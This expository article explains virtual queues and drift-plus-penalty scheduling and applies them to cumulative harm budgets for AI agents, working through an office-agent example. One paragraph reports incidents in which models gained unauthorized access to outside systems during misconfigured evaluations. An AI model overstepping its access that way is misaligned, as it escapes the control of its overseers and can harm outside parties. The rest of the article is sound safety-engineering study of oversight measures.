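# Virtual queues and Lyapunov drift for tracking AI safety budgets

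## Safety budgets and the origin of the method

A safety budget is a limit on the total harm a system may cause over many actions. One way of keeping such a budget comes from stochastic network optimization, a theory that engineers developed for scheduling traffic in data networks. The system keeps a counter, called a virtual queue, that rises when harm exceeds the permitted amount and falls when harm stays below it. As the counter rises, the system gives more weight to avoiding further harm. Proofs about this counter use Lyapunov drift, the average change per step in a single number that summarizes all of a system's queues.

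AI agents (language models that can operate tools such as email, databases and payment systems) act often enough for small harms to add up. A check on one action at a time can pass every step of a sequence that nobody would have approved as a whole. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes an agent that extracts a set of records through many small database queries, each of them permitted. Spending can add up in the same way. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes purchasing agents that all keep each order within a $50,000 cap but together exceed their owner's $250,000 limit for the trading day.

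*SafePred* (2026), which proposes a guardrail that predicts the later consequences of an agent's actions, says that current agent benchmarks cover immediate violations but leave out delayed or cumulative harm. It adds that in software maintenance and other long-running work, the most severe failures often do not come from an immediately dangerous action. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence about the harm an agent would do over ten thousand tasks.

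Volume also matters for rare and serious events, but an average can mislead there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training environments and other internal records of its Claude models. The search found four incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems, and no others of similar severity. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations where a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for ordinary use. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. An average that low would satisfy almost any budget, but it would not make the four intrusions acceptable.

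### An office agent and three kinds of limit

An office agent might answer mail, move meetings, edit shared files and pay invoices. For each task, it has three options. It can act directly, which is fastest but leaves the most room for mistakes, such as messaging the wrong client or overwriting a file. It can first check the recipient, file or amount, which takes longer but catches some of those mistakes. Or it can pass the task to a person, which takes up that person's time but removes most of the risk that comes from the agent.

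The best option depends on the task. Moving an internal meeting hardly needs a check, but a large payment to a new supplier should probably go to a person. If the agent passed every task to a person, it would do no harm, but it wouldn't get any work done either. So the office has to decide how much harm per task it will accept on average, which is called the allowance, *b*. It also has to choose from at least three kinds of limit.

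A limit on every action applies to each step separately. For example, an agent may never make a payment of more than $1,000 without a person's approval. Enforcing this limit requires no memory of earlier payments, because they don't affect whether the next one is allowed.

A time-average constraint limits a long-run average, and might allow an agent one misdirected message per thousand tasks. The agent can exceed that rate on single steps, so two mistakes in one morning do not break the constraint if the agent makes few enough later.

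A fixed total works differently again. Suppose the agent may never disclose more than 100 customer records to outsiders. Each disclosure uses up part of the total for good, and careful work afterwards restores none of it. (Some budgets of this kind start afresh after a set period, like the trading-day limit above, but within the period the same rule holds.)

A small calculation shows how far these limits come apart. Let the office score harm in points, with a cap of 5 points on any action, an average of 1 point per task and a total of 500 points:

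- An agent that causes 2 points of harm on every task never breaks the cap, but it runs at twice the permitted average.
- An agent that causes no harm on nine tasks and 10 points on the tenth meets the average and breaks the cap.
- An agent that causes exactly 1 point every time respects both the cap and the average forever. It uses up the fixed total on task 500 and breaks it on task 501.

A cap on each action keeps the total within a fixed budget only if the number of actions is also limited. With at most 100 actions, a cap of 5 points keeps the total within 500. With 100,000 actions, the cap would have to fall to 0.005 points, and the agent could do very little directly. A virtual queue avoids this problem by limiting the long-run average. It can be combined with a cap on each action, but it does not by itself enforce a fixed total.

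### Terms from probability and decision theory

The expectation of an uncertain quantity is its average over all possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the office agent's direct emails goes to the wrong person, and that the office scores such a mistake at 50 points. The expected harm of an email is then 50 divided by 1,000, or 0.05 points, even though nearly all emails cause no harm and a few cause 50 points each. Over 10,000 emails the expected total is 500 points, equivalent to ten mistakes, though the actual number of mistakes could be six or fifteen.

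Events are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when they all follow the same probabilities and none affects the others, as with rolls of a die. If the agent's emails are i.i.d., the chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 emails is about 63 percent, and the average harm per email settles near 0.05 points over a long enough run. Office work fits this assumption only roughly. One confusing address book can cause a cluster of mistakes, which breaks independence, and a new payment system can change the odds for every later task, so the events are no longer identically distributed.

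The difference between those two failures matters for the method. Georgiadis, Neely and Tassiulas (2006), in *Resource Allocation and Cross Layer Control in Wireless Networks*, assume i.i.d. conditions for simplicity and note that similar results hold more widely. They also simulated a network of 28 mobile users on a grid of 16 cells. In one version, each user jumped to a random cell in every time slot, which is i.i.d. In the other, users moved only to neighboring cells, so each position depended on the last. Average power use approached the same minimum, 0.303 watts per user, in both versions, though delays were slightly longer in the second. This is good evidence that the method tolerates some dependence, but it doesn't show how the method handles changing odds, because the share of time users spent in each cell was the same in both versions and didn't change partway through.

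A policy is a rule for choosing an action from the information at hand, such as "Check every external email, pass every payment to a person, do the rest directly." A policy can also involve chance, for example by checking a random half of all emails. The email-and-payment rule depends only on the current task. A policy that uses a virtual queue also depends on the record of past harm, so the agent may handle the same email differently after a day with a lot of harm. Georgiadis and colleagues compare their queue-based policies with the best policy that ignores the queues and responds only to current conditions. That policy is used only in the proof, so nobody has to find it or run it.

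The last term, the constrained Markov decision process, extends the Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice. At each step an agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version also attaches a cost to actions, and the aim is to maximize expected reward while keeping the expected total cost within a limit. Because the limit applies to an expectation, a policy can satisfy it even if some runs exceed it, which makes it a weaker guarantee than a cap on the total cost of every run.

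The decision process extends the basic network model by letting current choices affect later ones. In the model of Georgiadis and colleagues, the network's state covers things the controller cannot influence, such as the weather and the movement of users. An office agent does influence its future state. For example, giving a contractor access to a shared folder today changes what can go wrong next week.

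### From real queues to counters

The method began with queues of actual data. In 1992 Tassiulas and Ephremides published *Stability Properties of Constrained Queueing Systems and Scheduling Policies for Maximum Throughput*, which studied how to choose which links to switch on in each time slot in a radio network whose stations relay packets to one another. Nearby transmissions interfere, so only certain sets of links can operate at the same time, and packets for the other links wait in queues.

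Tassiulas and Ephremides judged a scheduling policy by its stability region, the set of arrival rates at which the queues don't grow without limit. They found a policy whose region contains that of every other policy. The rule, now known as backpressure or max-weight scheduling, gives priority on each link to the traffic whose queue most exceeds its queue at the receiving end. It needs no forecast of arrivals, because a growing queue already shows that part of the network needs more service. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, here the sum of the squared queue lengths, and shows that the policy tends to reduce this sum when it is large.

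Keeping queues short is rarely the only aim. A radio also uses power, and a scheduler that considers only queues will often transmit over a poor channel when it could have waited for a better one. In the early 2000s, Michael Neely of the University of Southern California, with Eytan Modiano and others, extended the approach to optimize a performance objective, such as low power use, while keeping the queues stable. A weight, *V*, sets how much the objective counts relative to the queues.

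Georgiadis and colleagues show the tradeoff between power and delay in a simulation of one transmitter with two queues. In each time slot, the transmitter could stay idle or use one watt to serve one queue, sending one, two or three packets depending on the channel. With *V* at zero, which is ordinary max-weight scheduling, it used 0.898 watts on average and had an average backlog of 2.5 packets. With *V* at 50, average power fell to 0.53 watts, close to the minimum of 0.518, and the average backlog rose to 21 packets.

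The most important step for safety budgets came in 2005, when Neely turned to the problem of sending as much data as possible under a limit on average power. In the slides for Neely's *Energy Optimal Control for Time Varying Wireless Networks*, the transmitter has a peak power limit in every slot and a smaller limit on its long-run average power. The scheduler can enforce the peak limit by ruling out any choice that breaks it, but the average limit is harder to enforce because no single slot violates it. Neely replaced the average limit with a "virtual power queue", a counter that holds no packets and records accumulated power use above the average limit. If the scheduler keeps this counter stable along with the real queues, the average limit holds. Neely could therefore apply the existing mathematics of queues to a long-run limit.

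A related journal paper, *Energy optimal control for time-varying wireless networks* (2006), addressed the companion problem of minimizing energy use. Its algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the minimum average power without knowing the traffic rates or channel statistics in advance. Georgiadis and colleagues also credit Stolyar, and Eryilmaz and Srikant, with developing related techniques at about the same time. Stolyar's algorithm tracks a running weighted average of each cost, while Neely's keeps a counter. Neely later presented the theory in a 2010 textbook, *Stochastic Network Optimization with Application to Communication and Queueing Systems*.

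By 2006 the mathematics was no longer specific to power. Georgiadis and colleagues wrote it for general "penalties", which are nonnegative, bounded quantities that result from the controller's decisions in each slot. In one of their examples, the penalty is each user's transmission power, with an average limit of 0.1 watts. They saw uses for the wider framework in packet switches, manufacturing and transportation. In theory, the penalty could also be the harm done by an office agent.

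That substitution still has to be tested, because the method was made for power and delay in networks, and its record there does not show that it can control harm. Some recent work comes closer to this use. *Safety-Aware AoI Scheduling for LEO Satellite-Assisted Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses "safety virtual queues" to limit how often a vehicle has to rely on data that is too old, but this is still network scheduling with a safety threshold added. *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (2026) moves further from networks, to models that learn one task after another. It uses a virtual queue for each earlier task to track how much of that task the model has forgotten.

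In both cases the system can measure what it counts, by reading the age of a message from a clock or testing a model again on an old task. But the office may not learn for weeks that a confidential file went to the wrong client, and the counter will have been too low for every decision made in the meantime. A transmitter that uses too much power today can also make up for it by staying idle tomorrow, while harm such as the leak of that file often can't be undone by later caution.

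## The virtual queue as a record of excess harm

A virtual queue needs only three numbers: its current reading *Q*(*t*), the harm *a*(*t*) from step *t*, and the allowance *b*. After each step the office adds the harm, subtracts the allowance and replaces any negative result with zero:

*Q*(*t* + 1) = max(*Q*(*t*) + *a*(*t*) − *b*, 0)

The counter starts at zero, and steps are numbered from 0, so *Q*(*T*) is the reading after *T* steps. A short proof connects this reading to average harm:

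1. The larger of a number and zero is never less than the number itself, so *Q*(*t* + 1) − *Q*(*t*) ≥ *a*(*t*) − *b* at every step.
2. Adding this up over *T* steps cancels every reading except the first and last. That leaves *Q*(*T*) ≥ total harm − *Tb*, so average harm is at most *b* + *Q*(*T*)/*T*.

Neely proves the same result for a counter that starts at any non-negative level in *Low Power Dynamic Scheduling for Computing Systems* (2011). The average excess over *T* steps is then at most (*Q*(*T*) − *Q*(0))/*T*. For example, an office could start a new agent's counter at 10 points, as if the agent were already 10 points over budget.

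The proof doesn't use probability, so the bound holds for every sequence of harms, including one chosen by an attacker. It also holds for an agent that ignores its budget. If the allowance is 1 point a day and the agent causes 2, the counter reads 100 after 100 days, and the bound on average harm is 2 points a day, which is correct. The counter therefore limits harm only if the agent's choices respond to it. The agent can still meet its budget in the long run if the counter keeps growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of steps. If the counter reads 100 after 10,000 steps, average harm is at most 0.01 points above the allowance.

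Here is the counter over eight days, with an allowance of 1 point a day. The last column leaves out the floor at zero.

| Day | Harm | Virtual queue | Counter without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

By the end of day 4, the agent has caused 5 points of harm, an average of 1.25 a day. The bound gives 1 + 2/4, or 1.5. The bound is higher than the actual average because the agent caused no harm on day 1 and the floor discarded the unused point, which comes to 0.25 a day over four days.

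### Why the counter stops at zero

Without the floor, the counter is the cumulative violation, which is total harm minus total allowance. It ends at −2 because the agent caused 6 points of harm against an allowance of 8. *On recurrence of the multidimensional Lindley process* (2017) describes how a floored process relates to the same running sum without a floor. The two move together except when the running sum reaches a new extreme, when the floored process stays at zero. In the table, the unfloored counter reaches new lows on days 1 and 7, and on each of those days the queue loses one point of unused allowance. The queue therefore always equals the unfloored counter minus the lowest level that counter has reached, including its starting value of zero.

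Those lost points matter when harm comes in a burst. Suppose the office stops the agent before a counter can pass 2. On day 9, the agent could cause 5 points of harm under the unfloored counter but only 3 under the queue. After 100 harmless days from a fresh start, the unfloored counter would stand at −100 and the agent could cause 103 points of harm in one day, while the queue would still limit it to 3.

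The unfloored counter might suit an electricity budget, since money saved last month can pay for power this month. It is harder to see why 100 quiet days should make a large leak of client files acceptable. The floor also has a literal meaning when people can repair the harm. If the office staff can repair 1 point of damage a day, the queue is their backlog of repairs. They can't repair mistakes the agent hasn't made yet, so a day with no backlog doesn't let them repair more later. When nobody can repair the harm, subtracting the allowance lowers the queue without undoing any damage, so a budget that never refills fits better.

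The floor makes the counter stricter than it needs to be to limit the long-run average. For the earlier agent that causes all its harm on every tenth task, the unfloored counter returns to zero after each harmful task, but the queue jumps to 9. An office that cares only about the average might reasonably find this too harsh.

The length of a step has a similar effect, because longer steps let quiet days offset harmful ones within the same step. If the office updated its counter every four days, with an allowance of 4 points, it would record 5 points of harm for days 1 to 4. The counter would then read 1 after day 4, when the daily queue reads 2.

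### A limit on every window

The queue's value also equals the largest excess over any window of steps ending at the current step, counting an empty window as zero. This property is probably more useful for safety than the bound on the average. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (Baron and Malov, 2025) gives it as an alternative definition of the same process.

The queue is always at least as large as the excess harm over any window ending now. It was at least zero when the window began, and it has since risen by at least the harm minus the allowance. If the window begins when the queue was last at zero, the queue equals that window's excess exactly, because the floor at zero has not changed any reading since then.

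On day 4 in the table, the window can start on any of four days:

- Day 4 alone has 2 points of harm against an allowance of 1, an excess of 1.
- Days 3 and 4 have 2 points against 2, so no excess.
- Days 2 to 4 have 5 points against 3, an excess of 2.
- Days 1 to 4 have 5 points against 4, an excess of 1.

The largest is 2, which is the queue's reading.

So if the queue never exceeds a cap *C*, no window of *n* steps contains more than *nb* + *C* points of harm. The converse also holds, so capping the queue is equivalent to limiting every window in this way. The queue in the table never exceeds 2, so any three consecutive days can contain at most 3 + 2 = 5 points, and days 2 to 4 contain exactly 5.

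Network engineers know this rule as the leaky bucket. Water drains from a bucket at a steady rate, here *b* per step, and each arrival adds some. The bucket overflows if too much arrives at once or if the average inflow exceeds the leak for too long. Network equipment uses this rule to check traffic, and may drop or delay packets that would cause an overflow. A token bucket instead tracks the room left in the bucket, *C* − *Q*. New tokens arrive at rate *b*, and the equipment discards any that exceed the bucket's capacity, which is equivalent to keeping the queue from falling below zero.

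Network calculus, a theory of worst-case delays and backlogs, starts from the same kind of limit. The textbook *Deterministic Network Calculus* credits Cruz's 1991 work with introducing envelopes defined by a burst size and a rate, which in a harm budget are *C* and *b*. An office can add the envelopes of several agents. If one agent causes at most *n* + 2 points of harm in any window of length *n*, and another at most 2*n* + 5, the two together cause at most 3*n* + 7. The office can therefore calculate the worst burst that many agents could cause together, even if they all fail on the same day. With 100 agents that each have a cap of 2, that burst could reach 200 points above the joint allowance, which may be far more than the office intended.

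### Waiting lines and change detection

The update rule is decades older than virtual queues. Queueing theorists call it Lindley's equation, after the statistician Dennis Lindley, and use it to calculate how long a customer waits at a single counter. Each customer's wait equals the previous customer's wait plus the previous customer's service time, minus the gap between their arrivals, or zero if the result is negative. Service time corresponds to harm, and the gap between arrivals corresponds to the allowance. If customers arrive one minute apart and need 0, 3, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 1 minutes of service, the waits from the second customer onward match the queue readings in the table.

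Ewan Page introduced the same recursion in 1954 to detect changes in a process, such as a machine starting to produce more faulty parts. In this setting, its value is called the CUSUM (cumulative sum) statistic, and Page's rule raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold. As Baron and Malov recount, Lorden and Moustakides later proved that for a given rate of false alarms, Page's rule has the shortest worst-case expected delay in detecting a change.

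A harm counter doesn't automatically share that optimality. The proof applies when each step adds a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a new observation fits the changed process than the original one. Harm minus allowance sometimes has this form. Suppose the agent's daily mistake counts are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. A counter with an allowance of 1 mistake a day is then Page's test for a rise from 0.5 mistakes a day to about 1.76. If the change is different, such as a shift to rarer but much larger mistakes, the counter may still detect it, but another test could be faster.

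Using the counter as an alarm also requires a different allowance from using it to limit average harm. Suppose an agent causes either 0 or 2 points of harm a day with equal probability, against an allowance of 1, so that its expected harm exactly meets its budget. Baron and Malov show that the expected reading after *n* steps is the sum, for *k* from 1 to *n*, of the expected excess over *k* steps (counting negative values as zero) divided by *k*. For this agent, the expected reading is about 7.5 points after 100 days and 79 after 10,000. A reading of 79 after 10,000 days adds less than 0.01 points a day to the bound on average harm, but the reading will eventually cross any fixed alarm threshold even if the agent's behavior has not changed. An office that wants to use the reading as an alarm therefore needs to set the allowance somewhat above the agent's normal rate of harm.

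### Several queues, scaling and resets

An office that wants separate limits for misdirected messages and wrong payments can give each its own queue and allowance. If both allowances are 1 point a day and the agent causes 2 points of harm a day through messages and none through payments, the message queue rises by 1 every day. A single queue for total harm, with an allowance of 2, would stay at zero. Separate queues prevent one kind of harm from using up the other's allowance, but adding a queue for the sum would cap the total more tightly.

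A virtual queue can enforce a minimum as well as a maximum, as Neely showed by simulating a processor with ten classes of task, each of which had to run at a minimum rate. Each class had a queue that rose by the amount of work due and fell when the processor completed a task of that class. After 10 million rounds, all ten rates met their targets to within five decimal places. An office could use the same method to make sure that people review at least 5 percent of an agent's tasks, with a counter that rises by 0.05 with every task and falls by 1 with every review. The office should expect less accuracy, though, because the average costs in Neely's simulation were known and never changed.

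Units matter when there are several queues. Recording losses in cents instead of dollars multiplies a queue's reading by 100 without changing how much loss is allowed, but the usual Lyapunov function, half the sum of the squared readings, then gives that queue 10,000 times as much weight. One way to put the queues on a common scale is to divide each reading by its allowance, which gives the number of harm-free steps needed to bring that queue back to zero. This still involves a judgment, because it gives each point of harm more weight when the allowance is stricter.

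Some variants gradually discount old harm. The queue in *Doubly-Bounded Queue for Constrained Online Learning* (2024) shrinks by a fixed fraction, η, at each step. It adds only harm above the allowance, and it never falls below a small positive minimum. If no step can exceed the allowance by more than *G*, the reading can never pass *G*/η, however badly the agent behaves. A bounded reading therefore no longer shows that average harm is under control. With η at 0.1 and an excess of 1 point every day, the reading levels off at 10 while the total excess keeps growing. The averaging proof still works if the bound includes what the queue has dropped, which adds η times the average reading. In this example, that adds 0.1 × 10, or 1 point a day, which matches the daily excess.

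*Adaptive Optimization for Stochastic Renewal Systems* (2024) instead clips its queues at a ceiling. Its bound on the average excess over consecutive tasks must allow for the largest possible excess on every task that begins near the ceiling, so the bound is useful only if the queue rarely gets that high. Clipping is different from the cap *C*. A cap of 2 requires something to stop the agent before the queue passes 2, whereas clipping at 2 lets an agent that causes 3 points of harm every day continue, with the queue at 2 every evening.

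Resets loosen the bound in a similar way. Each time the office sets the counter back to zero, the total harm allowed grows by the amount erased. With a cap of *C* and a reset every *m* steps, average harm can reach *b* + *C*/*m*. For an allowance of 1, a cap of 2 and a reset every five days, that is 1.4 points a day. The window limit weakens too, because the agent could cause 3 points just before a reset and 3 just after it, for a total of 6 points in two days instead of the 4 that the cap would otherwise allow.

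Partial resets also eventually erase the early record. *On reflected Lévy processes with collapse* (2025) studies a version of Lindley's recursion in which the level is multiplied at each step by a factor from 0 (full erasure) to 1 (no reset). If the factors are independent draws from one distribution and are not always 1, the effect of the starting level fades to nothing. Losing the early record may be acceptable after the office has investigated and repaired the old harm, but a reset on a fixed calendar date is harder to defend.

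### A safety queue for satellite-assisted driving

The satellite network in *Safety-Aware AoI Scheduling for LEO Satellite-Assisted Autonomous Driving* serves platoons, groups of vehicles that travel close together. It keeps a separate safety queue for each platoon's lead vehicle and each of three kinds of message. Collision alerts may be out of date in at most 1 percent of 20-millisecond time steps, platoon-control messages in 5 percent and map updates in 20 percent. Other queues track power use and optional switches between satellites.

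For collision alerts, "out of date" means more than five ticks old. Each out-of-date tick adds 1 to the queue, and every tick subtracts 0.01. One out-of-date tick therefore raises an empty queue to 0.99, which takes 99 up-to-date ticks, or about two seconds, to clear.

The paper compares its queue to a credit account, with a withdrawal for each late tick and a steady deposit from the budget. The comparison works if the queue measures the overdraft, not the balance. When the queue is at zero, nothing is owed and further deposits are lost, whereas an ordinary account would save them.

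In simulation, the full system sent late collision alerts in 0.99 percent of ticks, just inside the budget. Six other methods, which lacked these safety queues, unsurprisingly missed the target, with rates of 4.1 to 5.5 percent. A better test compared the full system with a version whose scheduler had the safety queues removed from its inputs and rewards. The rate rose from 1.00 to 4.57 percent without them, so the queues clearly made a difference. However, these rates are averages over three simulated runs, and 1.00 percent leaves no real margin.

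The average also doesn't show that late ticks cluster. A switch between satellites cuts the link for about 225 milliseconds, or 11 ticks, and an alert is out of date for roughly the last six or seven of them. The system met its budget only when switches were at least about 12 seconds apart. That is 600 ticks, so the 1 percent budget allows six late ones, about as many as one switch causes. A vehicle that has to brake during the late ticks gets no benefit from the on-time ticks before and after.

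The queue records these interruptions only because it updates more often than the scheduler, which makes decisions once a second. A model that measured interruptions in whole seconds would round each 225-millisecond interruption down to zero, so its safety queue would stay empty through every switch.

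## How the queue changes decisions

For the counter to limit harm, the agent's choices have to depend on its reading, and the usual way to connect the two is the drift-plus-penalty rule. For each option open to it, the agent computes

*V* × value − *Q* × expected harm

and takes the option with the highest score. Value measures how useful the option is, *Q* is the current reading, and *V* is a fixed weight that the office chooses in advance.

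### Where the rule comes from

The derivation begins with a Lyapunov function, here *L* = ½*Q*². Because *Q* is squared, each point of harm raises *L* by more when the queue is longer. A rise in *Q* from 2 to 3 adds 2.5 to *L*, while a rise from 100 to 101 adds 100.5. If *L* were equal to *Q*, each point would add the same amount however long the queue was, and the agent would have no reason to become more careful as it grew.

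Neely (2014), in *A Simple Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty for Stochastic Optimization*, gets from there to the rule in a few lines. For a single queue they are:

1. Square the queue update. Since max(*x*, 0)² is never more than *x*², *Q*(*t* + 1)² ≤ (*Q*(*t*) + *a*(*t*) − *b*)².
2. Expand the right-hand side, subtract *Q*(*t*)² from both sides and halve. This gives *L*(*t* + 1) − *L*(*t*) ≤ *Q*(*t*)(*a*(*t*) − *b*) + ½(*a*(*t*) − *b*)².
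3. Take the expectation, given the current reading. The left-hand side becomes the drift, Δ(*t*). If the last term averages at most some constant *B* whatever the agent does, then Δ(*t*) ≤ *B* + *Q*(*t*)(expected harm − *b*). This is the drift inequality.
4. Subtract *V* × value from both sides: Δ(*t*) − *V* × value ≤ *B* − *Q*(*t*)*b* − (*V* × value − *Q*(*t*) × expected harm).

The agent's choice doesn't affect *B* or *Q*(*t*)*b*, so the option with the highest score minimizes the right-hand side. The "penalty" in the rule's name is lost usefulness, which here is value with a minus sign.

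We can check step 2 against the eight-day table above. On day 4 the queue went from 1 to 2, so *L* rose by 1.5, from 0.5 to 2. The formula also gives 1 × (2 − 1) + ½ × 1² = 1.5. The formula differs from the actual change only when the floor at zero takes effect. On day 7, for example, *L* stayed at zero, but the formula gives an increase of ½.

The rule therefore minimizes a bound on the drift, with the squared term absorbed into *B*. *Timeliness-Oriented Scheduling and Resource Allocation in Multi-Region Collaborative Perception* (2026) also minimizes a bound of this kind for a problem with one yes-or-no decision, where the rule is to go ahead if *V* × utility exceeds *Q* × cost.

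The shortcut is harmless only when no single step can do much damage. When the queue is empty, the score is just *V* × value, so the agent would accept 10,000 points of expected harm for a tiny gain in value. The inequality would still hold, but *B* would have to be about 50 million, which is too large for the inequality to be useful. An office therefore has to exclude such actions before the agent scores its options.

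### The queue as a price

Dividing the score by *V* does not change which option wins:

value − (*Q*/*V*) × expected harm

In this form, *Q*/*V* is the amount of value the agent must gain to justify one more point of expected harm. It starts at zero, rises when harm exceeds the allowance and falls when harm is below it.

An agent that can adjust its action by degrees responds smoothly to the backlog, while an agent with only a few options has to switch between them. *Stochastic Network Utility Maximization* (Kadota, 2018) describes a network that adjusts how many packets it admits. With a logarithmic utility, the rule admits *V*/*Q* packets, so doubling the backlog *Q* halves the number admitted and doubling *V* doubles it.

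### The office agent with numbers

Suppose that every task gives the office agent the same three options, and that the allowance is 0.02 points per task.

| Option | Value | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 10 | 0.05 |
| Check first | 7 | 0.01 |
| Refer to a person | 0 | 0 |

Checking is worth less than acting directly because it takes time. Referral is worth nothing here because the person's time offsets the whole benefit of completing the task.

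Acting directly brings 3 more points of value than checking and 0.04 more points of expected harm, so it is the better choice while *Q*/*V* is below 3/0.04 = 75. Checking brings 7 more points of value than referral and 0.01 more points of expected harm, so it is better than referral while *Q*/*V* is below 7/0.01 = 700. The agent should therefore act directly while *Q* is below 75*V*, check between 75*V* and 700*V*, and refer above that.

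Suppose *V* is 1 and the office enters the expected harm of each action in the queue. Each direct action adds 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 to the reading, which reaches 75 after 2,500 tasks. Until then the agent acts directly every time, and its expected harm per task is two and a half times the allowance. Then it starts checking. Each check lowers the reading by 0.01, so the agent settles into a cycle of one direct action and three checks. Over each cycle, the average value is (10 + 3 × 7)/4 = 7.75 and the average expected harm is exactly 0.02.

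No policy that meets the allowance can do better than 7.75. Checking every task gives 7 and leaves half the allowance unused. Mixing direct action with referral gives only 4, because the agent would have to refer three tasks in five. The agent arrives at one part direct action to three parts checking by comparing two scores at a time as the queue rises and falls, without being given that ratio.

A smaller *V* changes the start but not, within limits, the long run:

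| *V* | First switch | Later reading | Repeating pattern | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | after 2,500 tasks | about 75 | 1 direct, 3 checks | 7.75 |
| 0.01 | after about 25 tasks | about 0.75 | 1 direct, 3 checks | 7.75 |
| 0.00001 | after 1 task | 0 to 0.03 | 1 direct, 2 referrals | 3.33 |

In the last row, checking is the best option only while the queue is between 0.00075 and 0.007. One direct action raises the queue from zero to 0.03, well above that range, so the agent refers the next task. The queue falls to 0.01, still too high for checking, so the agent refers another. This returns the queue to zero, and because it can't go lower, 0.01 points of unused allowance are lost. The agent never checks anything, loses more than half the value, and causes only 0.0167 points of harm per task. In this example, the agent keeps the good mix for any *V* above roughly 0.00004.

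So for most values of *V*, the weight determines how much excess harm builds up before the agent changes its behavior, but doesn't affect the mix it eventually reaches. The excess is 75 points with *V* at 1 and 0.75 points with *V* at 0.01. With *V* at 1, the agent earns 2.25 more points of value per task over the first 2,500 tasks than it does later. This gives the office a one-time gain of 5,625 points, or 75 points of value for each point of excess harm. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the harm consists of. If it consists of misdirected emails at 50 points each, the excess amounts to one and a half extra mistakes.

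### Why the reading settles

Huang and Neely (2009), in *Delay Reduction via Lagrange Multipliers in Stochastic Network Optimization*, explain why the reading hovers around one level. That level is a Lagrange multiplier, the price at which the best trade between value and harm just uses up the allowance. Below it, the agent's choices cause more harm than the allowance on average and the queue rises. Above it, they cause less and the queue falls. Huang and Neely prove that the level is exactly proportional to *V*, which is why the office agent's reading settles near 75 × *V*. They also show that, over the long run, the chance of finding the queue far from this level shrinks exponentially with distance. (Reinforcement learning uses similar prices, which an algorithm learns during training.)

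One of the paper's examples has the same structure as the office agent. A transmitter has to send half a packet per time slot on average, using as little power as possible, but it can send only at rates of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1. It uses the least power by sending at ¼ and ¾ equally often. The rule finds this mix because the queue stays near 1.67*V*, where the two rates score the same. Similarly, an office that reviews tasks one at a time will see the agent check some and skip the check on others that look identical, which is how the method is supposed to work.

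The queue takes time to reach that level. In a sample run by Huang and Neely with *V* at 50, it took about 1,500 time slots. They suggest starting the queue above zero. With *V* at 1, an office agent whose queue starts at 75 would mix direct actions and checks from its first tasks and avoid the 75 points of excess.

But the office has to know the number 75 beforehand. Huang and Neely propose running the system until it settles and reading the queue level then, but for a safety budget this means allowing the excess harm once to measure it. Their quicker method is to guess a very high starting level, run the system briefly, and adjust the guess according to whether the queue rises or falls. This seems much better suited to a harm budget, because an agent that starts with too high a reading is too cautious at first.

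### What the office needs to know

To score a task, the agent needs the queue's current reading, a list of options, and the value and expected harm of each. If the list is short, the calculation takes a few multiplications. The agent doesn't need to know how many risky tasks will arrive tomorrow, or how likely any kind of task is.

The same weight on expected harm can lead to different choices on different tasks. Suppose the weight is 75 and the next task is to move an internal meeting, where acting directly has an expected harm of 0.001 points. Acting directly scores 10 − 0.075 = 9.925, well above the 7 for checking first, so the agent moves the meeting without checking. For a large payment to a new supplier, suppose the expected harm is 2 points if the agent pays directly and 0.2 if it checks first. The scores are 10 − 150 = −140 for paying directly, 7 − 15 = −8 for checking and 0 for referral,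 so the agent refers the payment to a person. With an empty queue, it would have paid directly.

In *Adaptive Utility Optimization for Stochastic Renewal Systems*, Neely (2026) argues against trying to estimate the future. In Neely's model, each task arrives with a table listing the duration, profit, energy use and quality of every option. The controller sees the table for the current task but has no information about later ones. The best policy depends on the probabilities of all possible tables, which can involve too many numbers to estimate in a reasonable time. Neely's algorithm instead keeps a small set of weights and adjusts them after each task.

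That paper also considers tasks that take different lengths of time, which the office example leaves out. In one of its tables, the first option earns a profit of 3.6 in 5.1 units of time and the third earns 3.0 in 2.7, so the third earns less per task but more per unit of time. Neely shows that picking the option with the best rate for each task separately doesn't generally give the best long-run rate, and develops a different algorithm for this problem. In the office, an allowance per task would permit as much harm from a ten-second email as from a two-hour contract review.

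The rule also looks only one step ahead, so its inputs have to include any later consequences. *RCCDA* (2025) uses a virtual queue to decide when to update a deployed model as its data change, within an average resource budget. Updating uses resources now, while the benefit comes later. The paper therefore adds the loss from changing data to the score for *not* updating, which makes updating compare more favorably. It acknowledges that, with or without this change, applying the rule doesn't directly solve the long-run problem. An office would face the same difficulty with the contractor's access to a shared folder. If the estimate of expected harm covers only today, the agent will score the action as nearly harmless.

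### Units and several kinds of harm

A value of *V* is meaningless without its units. Switching from dollars to cents gives a queue 10,000 times as much weight, so *V* must also be 10,000 times as large to keep the agent's choices unchanged. If the office multiplies all its value scores by 10, *V* must be divided by 10. A *V* copied from another system is therefore useful only if the units match.

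With several kinds of harm, each queue sets its own price and the rule adds up the costs:

*V* × value − (*Q*₁ × expected harm of kind 1 + *Q*₂ × expected harm of kind 2 + …)

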